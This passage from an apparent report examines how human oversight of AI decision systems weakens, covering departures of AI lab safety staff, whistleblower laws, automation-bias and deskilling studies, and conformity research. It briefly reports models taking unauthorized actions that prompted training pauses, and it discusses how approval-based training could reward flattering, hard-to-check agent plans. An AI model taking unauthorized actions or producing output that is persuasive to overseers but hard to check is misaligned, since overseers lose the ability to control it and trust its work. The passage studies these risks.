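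Colleagues may go quiet whichever account is true. If they know that someone lost her job after working with outside evaluators, but don't know which rule she broke, they can't tell what is still allowed. Cautious colleagues will avoid things the company never meant to forbid. OpenAI could publish the rule and examples of permitted contact, which would reduce this effect without reinstating anyone. The researchers wrote in their letter that former colleagues had already become afraid to speak. Because the researchers are in a dispute with the company, their claim needs support from people who still work there.

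### Whether objectors should leave

On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, published an open letter urging people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. Bengio (2026) acknowledges reasons to stay, including access to information and resources the public lacks. But he argues that the companies' safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model. He also quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race and kept their heads down. Bengio has an interest in persuading such people to leave, since his nonprofit, LawZero, wants to recruit them, though he may well have founded it because he already held these views.

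The obvious drawback of his advice is a more agreeable staff, and the effect on hiring could be larger than the effect on departures. Suppose half the recruits to a company's safety teams would object to a risky launch, and 20% of all safety staff leave each year. In the long run, half the staff would be objectors. If a campaign raised the objectors' leaving rate to 30%, their long-run share would fall to 40%. If it also discouraged objectors from applying, so that they made up only 30% of recruits, their share would settle at 22%. Recruitment matters especially at a company as young as OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that Robinson could describe himself as among its longest-serving employees after three and a half years.

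Yet Coxon's departure made some of his former colleagues speak more openly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon that staff believed AI could kill everyone. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that more senior employees were more worried. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join METR, decided to explain his departure sooner because of Coxon's post. Within days, the post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios.

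Employees who stay can also pressure their company collectively. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that, partly in response to such concerns, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorized actions by their models. Those incidents were probably at least as important a reason for the pause. The pause was limited, since OpenAI began training a much more powerful model at the end of August.

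Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, gives a better reason for leaving than publicity alone. He argues that a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out, and that independent evaluators can change this. But evaluators need employees who will talk to them, just as the Australian Ombudsman needed candid officials, and METR would have fewer contacts inside the companies if every safety-minded employee left to join it.

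Leaving seems most useful when the person knows something outsiders don't, or when managers have already stopped listening. It does the most harm when the person can still stop a bad decision and nobody similar will take the job. Ruth can stop 40 letters a month, and no newspaper would report her resignation. Most people who work with an AI decision-maker are in her position, so few of their resignations would inform the public.

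### Legal protection and lawful mistakes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 1, 2026. It bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The protection covers employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that probably includes many safety researchers but not every engineer. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously and send them monthly updates on the company's response.

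The EU's AI Office, which supervises the companies behind general-purpose models, opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also protected people from retaliation at work for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Once the act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a European caseworker could report that her agency had failed to provide proper human oversight of a scoring model, though a wrong score would not be a breach in itself.

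No equivalent federal law exists in the United States. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced a bill in May 2025, and MeriTalk reported plans for a companion bill in the House. The Senate referred its bill to committee on May 15, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows no action since. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that support the bill and cites restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for it.

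The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover employees and contractors of businesses that use AI, as well as those that build it. It would protect them for reporting a violation of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI. They would need only a reasonable belief, even if it proved mistaken. An employee whose employer retaliated could get her job back with double back pay. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first, which would address agreements like OpenAI's and the secrecy of private arbitration.

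| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What it protects | Would it cover a lawful but wrong refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Reports of catastrophic risks or violations of the act, by certain staff of leading AI developers | No |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | In force | Reports of breaches of the AI Act | No, unless the refusal reveals a breach |
| Proposed US federal law | Not enacted | Reports of federal violations, serious dangers or security lapses | Usually no |

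It is not always clear whether a decision is unlawful or only mistaken. If federal rules required the county to count a farm worker's yearly income, and the model led it to count only the busiest months, Ruth would be reporting a violation of federal law. If the rules left the county to assess each claimant's income, and the model assessed it badly, she would probably have no protection under the bill. The sub-postmasters would also have had difficulty claiming protection, because Horizon was not AI.

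These measures also limit whom a person can tell. SB 53 and the federal bill protect reports to public authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act. Neither lists outside evaluators, so an employee who gave METR information without permission could not rely on them for that disclosure. Taylor needed an answer more than protection, and two of these measures require one. SB 53 requires monthly updates, and the EU directive requires most larger employers to follow up on internal reports and give feedback within about three months. But these duties apply only to the kinds of report each law covers, so neither would make a manager respond to a complaint about a lawful mistake.

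The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, an older American law, comes closer to covering Ruth's kind of objection. It protects most federal employees who report gross mismanagement, even if nobody has broken a law, and many states have similar rules for their own staff. Letting a model wrongly refuse hundreds of farm workers despite repeated warnings might count as gross mismanagement, but using one that was wrong slightly more often about farm workers than about others probably would not.

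## Retraining, deference and loss of skill among those who remain

Legal protection can't help a caseworker who no longer notices the model's mistakes. Suppose Ruth and Daniel have both left the benefits office. Their former colleagues are free to object, but according to the argument's fourth premise, they do so less than they used to. The relevant measure is the share of the model's wrong recommendations that they stop, since overrides can also fall because the model has improved.

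A reviewer might override the model less often even if the model stays the same and the claims are similar. She may have learned when the model is reliable and stopped overruling it needlessly. She may defer to it, letting through mistakes she would have caught on her own. Or she may have lost the skill to catch them. The larger agency could tell these apart by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones, holding back any letters that result, and also giving reviewers similar files without a score.

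The table shows invented results for a model that is wrong on 1,000 of every 10,000 claims.

| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations stopped | Similar files judged correctly without a score | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 97% | 60% | 60% | 8.7% |
| Justified trust | 99% | 60% | 60% | 6.9% |
| Deference | 99% | 35% | 60% | 4.4% |
| Lost skill | 99% | 35% | 35% | 4.4% |

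Deference and lost skill produce the same override rate, but they need different remedies. A reviewer who defers may only need more time or a reason to check the AI's decisions, while one who has lost the skill needs practice.

### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers who study automation bias use a similar method. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

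Doctors offered error-free AI recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the average drop on those cases was about 28 points. Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants did so. The drop was therefore probably larger among doctors who read the bad advice.

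The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may be help that the second group missed rather than harm from the flawed recommendations. Those recommendations lowered the doctors' score by less than two points if they would have scored 75% unaided, but by nearly 12 if they would have scored 85%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have an unaided baseline, and wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below it.

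Another way to get a baseline is to have people answer before they see the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 physicians in dermatology who each answered 16 questions. After each answer, the physician saw an AI assistant's response, with citations to medical sources, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

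Chanda and colleagues also separated good reliance on the assistant from bad. Physicians switched to the assistant's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Somebody who always followed the assistant would score 100% and 0% on these measures, so the physicians were exercising some judgment, but they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the assistant contradicted them.

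Physicians followed the assistant's advice much more often when they thought at least one citation supported it. In those cases they adopted right advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise, but they also gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 65% of the time, compared with 8%. Relying on citations was sensible on average, because the assistant was right more often when its sources supported its answer, but it failed when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. The 65% and 8% figures rest on only 48 decisions, and physicians already persuaded by an answer may have been more likely to see support for it in the source.

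### How far the experiments apply to real work

Automation bias predates language models, and in 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies of it from aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes their conclusion that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to attend to at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake from this earlier research. People act on an automated system's wrong advice, and they overlook problems that it fails to flag. Planted refusals would reveal the first kind, as when a caseworker lets a wrong refusal go out, but not the second, as when she pays an ineligible claimant because the score was low.

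Some of the evidence comes from people with little reason to be careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that several studies showing automation bias used online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks. The doctors in Pakistan had relevant expertise too, but no patient depended on their answers.

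Results from real clinics are more reassuring but harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But if the chatbot and the doctors usually agree, a doctor could accept its few mistakes without changing the overall pattern of the notes.

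Evidence from personnel decisions is more limited. In an exploratory experiment, *Fired by an algorithm?*, Bartosiak and Modlinski (2022) gave 76 people five scenarios in which a biased algorithm recommended strict discipline for an employee. They found that the recommendations could influence participants' decisions, but the participants weren't deciding about real colleagues.

Lowering the quota of claims might not reduce deference in Ruth's office on its own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes earlier research in which some studies found that people relied on automation more when hurried and others found that they relied on it less. A caseworker with extra time may also spend it on something other than checking the score.

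All of these experiments compare people given different advice over a short period. They are good evidence that wrong recommendations can mislead competent staff from the day a system arrives. They don't establish that the same staff catch fewer errors after a year, which would have to be true for the premise to explain a decline over time.

### When following the system is reasonable

A person can miss an error and still have been right to trust the system. Suppose a caseworker judges 80% of claims correctly on her own, the model judges 95% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Since a claimant is either eligible or not, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. Only the caseworker is right on 4% of claims (0.80 × 0.05), and only the model is right on 19% (0.20 × 0.95). The model is right in 83% of their disagreements, so with nothing else to go on, she should follow it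 every time.

She would then decide 95% of claims correctly, so her trust would be justified, but she would catch none of the model's errors. She should rely on her own judgment where she knows more than the model. If she is right about 95% of farm workers' claims and the model about 70%, she is right in 89% of their disagreements. How much trust is justified would therefore depend on the type of claim, and the agency should report the results of its planted errors separately for each type. If reviewers failed to stop errors on claims they judge well unaided, that would be a sign of deference.

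Relying on AI can also help a great deal. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 participants. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and their screen-reading workload fell by 44%. The number of cancers found between screenings did not rise, so the time saved does not seem to have come from careless reading.

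Professionals sometimes trust a model too little. Sánchez also describes a trial in which doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%. Those doctors would probably have made better diagnoses if a manager had persuaded them to defer more. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites newer reviews in which doctors with language models do better than doctors alone on several measures, although the benefit varies widely between models and types of case.

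### Colonoscopies without AI in Poland

Deskilling takes longer to study because researchers must test people without the system after they have used it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes precancerous growths called adenomas. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the procedure.

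Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648.

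The study included only doctors who worked in both periods, so good doctors leaving can't explain the fall. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If so, the problem may be inattention rather than lost knowledge, and it might pass quickly.

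But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to start using AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried. Records of how long each inspection took would help settle this, but the researchers didn't have them.

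The results for the AI-assisted procedures also raise doubts. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI in the first period. The tool may not have fully made up for the doctors' lost attention, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The centers with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if some of their early success had been luck.

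*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes published objections to the study, including that the rate at which doctors found advanced growths did not significantly decline. They found 0.062 advanced adenomas per procedure before the tool arrived and 0.063 afterward. Doctors may have missed only small growths, which matter less, or their skill may not have changed.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate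 after its removal was 36.3%, not significantly different from their starting rate.

The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill might disappear after doctors stop using the tool. Their trial was also too small to rule out a modest decline, because the results for experienced doctors could reflect anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. Benefits reviewers are more like the Polish doctors, since an agency that adopts a scoring model is likely to keep using it.

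### Skills that never form

Randomized experiments can isolate the effect of AI on unaided performance, but so far most have done so only over minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants a series of fraction problems. Some participants could ask an AI assistant for help until the researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. In the better controlled of two such experiments (585 people analyzed), those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone.

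The loss seems to depend on how people used the assistant. Participants who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. This comparison is weaker because participants chose how to use the assistant. Their pay also didn't depend on their answers, so some may have seen little point in working hard after losing the assistant.

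*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. The study also found that people's scores with AI overstated how well they later did alone. An agency that judged reviewers only by decisions they made after seeing the AI's score could likewise overestimate how well they would do without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that experiments of this kind don't by themselves establish lasting loss of skill.

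AI may harm the skills of new staff more than those of experienced staff. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling from "never-skilling", in which a person never develops an ability because AI does the work that would have taught it. It also describes "mis-skilling", in which a person learns the system's errors. Ruth learned to judge seasonal income before the model was introduced. Her replacement might learn from hundreds of high scores that farm workers are usually ineligible, and would then repeat the model's mistake even with the score hidden.

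The researchers who studied Allegheny County's hotline had the same worry about call workers hired after its risk tool arrived. If they were right, ordinary turnover could weaken oversight even when objectors leave no faster than anyone else. The office could delay this by having recruits decide claims without the score at first, but the recruits would make some mistakes that the model would have prevented.

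### When overseeing AI agents weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, itself harms the overseer's abilities. A person using an agent often has to pursue her own goal, follow what the agent is doing and approve its next step, all at once. The agent produces plans and records of its actions faster than she can read them, and after many requests for permission she stops paying close attention.

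She also stops doing the underlying work, so she gets less practice at it and knows less about the situation when something goes wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. The more reliably a system runs, the less prepared its operator is to take over in a rare emergency. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that oversight degrades the person doing it.

Retraining adds a feedback loop. Developers train many models on people's ratings and judge agents partly by whether users approve of their work. A tired overseer may approve a plan because it reads well. If developers treat her approval as a sign of success, training will reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The next version of the agent will then be harder to oversee, and its overseers will approve its plans even less carefully.

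The evidence for these steps is uneven. Experiments with planted errors support the claim that people accept wrong output. Short experiments support the claim that using AI can make people perform worse without it, and the Polish study is weaker evidence that this can happen at work. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on users' own accounts, early studies of programmers and research on older automation. None of this work measures how well the same overseers find an agent's errors before and after months of supervising it.

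The feedback loop is a conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a possibility. They cite evidence that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, so training on approval could plausibly reward the wrong qualities. Nobody has yet traced the whole loop from tired overseers through training to an agent whose mistakes are harder to see.

In the larger agency's example, the share of accepted recommendations that are wrong rises from 4.4% to 6.9% in a year if the model does not improve. A developer who retrained the model on accepted recommendations would teach it those mistakes. Scattered mistakes might largely cancel out, but if many of them involved farm workers, the model would learn a false rule about those workers. Retraining on audited answers would avoid this.

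Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize as it works. Still, some adaptation seems to occur, since experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent approved fewer steps but interrupted it more. It is unknown whether they caught more of its errors.

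Another objection is that better training will make agents reliable enough to need little oversight. Mitchell and colleagues consider this unproven, and note that training guided by careless ratings could make the problem worse. They also worry that people will have less chance to correct the models as developers increasingly replace human ratings with feedback from AI. But if fewer human approvals enter training, the careless ones will also do less damage.

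### Training people to comply or to check

Retraining can restore people's ability to object to a system or discourage them from objecting. At naviHealth, managers questioned whether coordinators who repeatedly asked for longer stays needed retraining. If people are sent on a course for disagreeing with the system, and the course counts as a success when they agree with it afterward, they will learn to comply even if the course materials encourage independent judgment. A course that grades people on whether they find the system's errors gives them a reason to look for them.

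In the trial in Pakistan, flawed advice lowered doctors' scores even after 20 hours of instruction, which is discouraging for general courses. The trial can't show that the instruction was useless, because every participant had received it and untrained doctors might have done worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another randomized trial, in which all 60 doctors had training in AI. To measure what a course adds, researchers would have to give it to a random half of the participants and show everyone the same flawed advice.

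Seeing an automated aid fail may do more than a warning to make people check its advice. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some participants saw the aid fail during training, while others only heard that it could. Those who had seen it fail later checked more of the evidence before accepting its diagnoses. The experiment was small, and checking more evidence doesn't guarantee that a person will recognize an error.

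Medical schools have begun to teach in a similar way. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked with a chatbot. Such exercises need to include convincing errors by the AI. Telling the physicians in the dermatology study to check sources would not have been enough, because they did examine the assistant's citations and were most likely to abandon a correct answer when a source seemed to support the wrong one.

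A course can also make people too suspicious. The table compares three invented courses by the mistakes that remain in 10,000 claims, counting both the wrong recommendations that reviewers accept and the right ones they overturn.

| What the course teaches | Wrong recommendations stopped | Right recommendations overturned | Mistakes if the model is wrong 10% of the time | Mistakes if it is wrong 5% of the time |
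|---|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 60% | 3.3% | 700 | 517 |
| Compliance | 35% | 1% | 740 | 420 |
| General suspicion | 70% | 10% | 1,200 | 1,100 |
| Checking | 70% | 3.3% | 600 | 467 |

General suspicion is the worst of the three, although it stops as many errors as checking does. With the more accurate model, compliance leaves the fewest mistakes, which is a real argument for teaching it. But reviewers taught to comply would stop only 35% of wrong recommendations. If a database fault suddenly produced 2,000 wrongful refusals, they would let 1,300 through, while reviewers taught to check would let through 600.

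The effects of any course may fade. Half of the flawed group's cases in the Pakistani trial contained errors, but a caseworker who handles 400 claims a month with a model that is wrong 2% of the time sees only about eight errors a month. She gets little practice at finding them and many reminders that the model is usually right. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI to maintain skills, and planted errors to show when someone needs a break or more training. They also warn that employers could use this monitoring to evaluate staff. Reviewers who expected that would have a reason to override anything that looked like a test, and the agency would again be teaching general suspicion.

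## Conformity and dissent in groups

A reviewer who still has the skill and time to catch a wrong recommendation may accept it because everyone around her does. If so, when a few objectors leave, the remaining reviewers could object less, even though nobody has retrained or threatened them.

### Asch's experiments with an ally

The best-known evidence that one dissenter can make such a difference comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), he describes groups of seven to nine male students who said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one of the students were secretly following his instructions, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer. The remaining student heard most of the others answer before he spoke.

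People judging the lines under ordinary conditions made mistakes less than 1% of the time. Against a unanimous majority, 123 students gave the wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never gave in, and some gave in nearly every time.

A single opponent hardly affected the students' answers. Two opponents raised the error rate to 13.6% and three raised it to 31.8%, but larger majorities added little. Unanimity mattered more than the size of the majority. When one other person gave the right answers, students made only a quarter as many errors, for an error rate of about 9%. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which draws on Asch's other reports, describes a fall from about 32% to 5.5%. The error rate also fell to 9% when the dissenter chose a wrong line that was even further off than the majority's.

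In another version of Asch's experiment, the others all began by answering correctly and then gradually switched to the wrong answer, until the student was alone. The student almost always stayed independent while anyone still agreed with him, and conformed much more once nobody did. This result is the main reason to think that losing the last open objector matters more than losing the first.

How the student lost the ally also mattered. When the ally gave right answers for six rounds and then joined the majority, the student's errors rose to about the level of students who had never had an ally. They rose less when the ally left the room for an announced appointment with the dean. If offices work the same way, Ruth's colleagues would object less after she began approving the scores than after she resigned.

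The effect of departures would also depend on where the objectors work. The larger agency started with 20 skeptics, and six left. Suppose the 20 had worked in pairs on ten teams, and that losing an ally cuts a skeptic's overrides in the same proportion as it cut correct answers in Asch's experiment, from about 91% to 63%. If the six who left came from six different teams, six of the remaining skeptics would each be the only skeptic on their team, and their override rate would fall from 25% to about 17%. The average for all 14 remaining skeptics would fall to about 22%, a third of the way to the 15% in the example. If the six came from only three teams, no remaining skeptic would lose an ally, and the average would stay at 25%.

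A lone skeptic on one of the agency's three-person panels would face only two opponents, and the students in Asch's experiments usually held out against two. The greater danger is that most panels would have no skeptic at all once skeptics became scarce.

### Replications with money and politics

*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) cites a review of 44 close replications of the basic experiment, in which people gave the wrong answer 25% of the time on average. In the paper's own version, 210 people recruited at the University of Bern each faced five confederates. The error rate was 33%, and it fell to 25% among those who earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer.

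Franzen and Mader then asked political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power. On average, the share of people who said yes was 38 percentage points higher when the rest of the group had said yes than when it had said no. They didn't test the effect of an ally, so their results confirm that a unanimous group exerts pressure but don't show how much one dissenter relieves it.

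Judging a benefits claim is harder than comparing lines, and difficulty may change how incentives affect conformity. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which a reward for accuracy halved conformity on an easy task but increased it on a difficult one. The experiment had only 90 participants, but the result makes sense, because someone who badly wants the right answer and can't work it out has good reason to copy the others. A caseworker who cares about claimants might therefore follow her colleagues more closely on the claims she finds hardest.

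### Groupthink and its critics

In *Groupthink* (1971), the psychologist Irving Janis argued that the wish to agree can also ruin the decisions of close-knit groups of very able people. He saw cohesion as the main condition, and thought the danger increased if the group was cut off from outsiders, had a leader who promoted a favorite option, had similar members, lacked a methodical way of deciding, or was under severe stress.

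Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members think the group can't fail, and they never doubt its morality. They explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They put pressure on anyone who expresses doubts, keep their own doubts to themselves and take silence for unanimous agreement. Some become "mindguards", who shield the leader from unwelcome information.

His examples included President Kennedy's decision to back the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Arthur Schlesinger, one of Kennedy's advisers, objected strongly in a memorandum but said little in meetings. The president's brother told Schlesinger the decision was made and he should not push the matter. At the most important meeting, Kennedy asked the members one by one for their votes but did not call on Schlesinger, whose misgivings he knew about.

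Janis compared several such failures with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. But he knew how each decision had turned out before he looked for symptoms, and a researcher can probably find somebody who kept quiet in the records of any failed policy.

He also distinguished groupthink from fear. In his account, members suppress their doubts unintentionally because they have absorbed the group's norms, which is closer to changing their minds than to keeping quiet. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes a reanalysis by McCauley, who disagreed about two of the cases, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam. He concluded that members of those groups had agreed publicly without being privately convinced. If McCauley was right, an invitation to speak might have been enough to bring out their objections.

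Esser also reviewed 11 laboratory studies, which gave little support to Janis's claim about cohesion, and three of them found less self-censorship in cohesive groups. The evidence about leaders was more consistent. In most of those that examined leadership, groups whose leader was directive or pushed a preferred solution mentioned fewer facts or considered fewer options. In Leana's study, these groups tended to adopt the leader's solution, although their members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups did. A manager who opens a meeting by defending the scoring model might produce the same kind of agreement. A score shown before anyone has read the file might too, although these experiments studied only human leaders.

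Aldag (2022) is harsher in *Groupthink – a monument to truthiness?*. He reports an experiment by Park that tested 23 predictions of groupthink theory and found support for two and significant results against seven. Aldag finds no evidence that the symptoms occur together as a syndrome. He accepts that groups can rely too heavily on agreement, but points out that Asch and others had shown this before Janis. The theory's poor record also reflects a lack of research, since *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) found that only a few of the model's 24 variables had been adequately tested.

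The fourth premise depends only on pressure from a unanimous group, and perhaps from a leader who has made his preference clear, rather than on the whole syndrome. The evidence for both kinds of pressure is fairly good. The results on cohesion are weak, so a friendly team is not necessarily a warning sign, and people who like each other may find it easier to disagree.

### Real and assigned dissenters

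If one dissenter can free others to disagree, an organization that has lost its objectors could assign somebody to object. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as having a real dissenter. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant favored low compensation in a legal case and learned that two others agreed with her. In some groups, a third person argued for high compensation. He made the same arguments each time, but participants learned either that this was his true opinion or that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate.

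The devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes a later experiment in which genuine dissent again worked better, as measured by the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explained that people are stimulated to think when someone really believes another view, but find it hard to argue with someone who is pretending.

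Later work suggests that an assigned dissenter is still better than none. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) studied groups' tendency to look for information that supports their first preference. A devil's advocate reduced this bias, though less than real disagreement did. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) studied the same question with 201 employees and managers, who resemble a benefits office's staff more than students do.

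The two kinds of dissent may also work together. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey had groups of three repeatedly decide how to divide money between two options, a task in which people tend to stick with a losing choice. Groups with both real differences of opinion and a devil's advocate did this less. Perhaps having a devil's advocate made it easier for people who already disagreed to say so. If so, appointing one would help Daniel speak up but wouldn't make up for his absence.

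Disagreement is especially useful when each person knows something the others don't. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. No member alone had enough information to identify the best one. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same weaker candidate hardly ever chose the best one, and groups that began with disagreement did better. In the benefits office, Ruth may know about seasonal work and the technician about the model's data. If both start out trusting the score, they have little reason to share what they know.

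### Panels of AI advisers

People may also conform to AI systems that agree with one another. Earlier experiments with robots gave mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one version of Asch's experiment in which people did not significantly conform to robots and another in which they did. A third study found that children went along with robots while adults tended to resist.

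*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested AI advisers on tasks with right answers. Participants made 50 predictions about people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether somebody would want a second date. After each prediction, they saw advice from one, three or five AI models, each right 70% of the time, and could change their answer. Of the study's 348 participants, 260 were in this part.

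The table shows what happened with three advisers when a participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous | One adviser dissents | Gave up a wrong answer for a right majority: unanimous | One adviser dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

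When one adviser dissented, people were much more likely to stand by a sound objection, but also more likely to stand by an unsound one. Their final answers in these disputed cases were no more accurate overall. With five advisers, people switched to the majority's answer less often when one adviser dissented, at 38% compared with 67% on reoffending and 42% compared with 65% on dating. The difference on income, 74% compared with 88%, was not statistically significant.

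These figures probably overstate the effect of dissent itself. Tsuchiya and Baba used the models' own disagreements rather than assigning an adviser to disagree, and unanimous panels were right more often. Participants may have noticed that the disputed cases were harder. Some of their deference to unanimous panels was also sensible, for the same reason that a caseworker should often follow a model more accurate than she is.

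Lee and Lee (2026) did control who disagreed in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*. They had 127 people in Britain and the United States discuss factual and value questions with three AI agents in a group chat. For some participants, all three agents opposed their view throughout. For others, one agent opposed it and two supported it. In a third version, the two supporters switched to opposing it one at a time.

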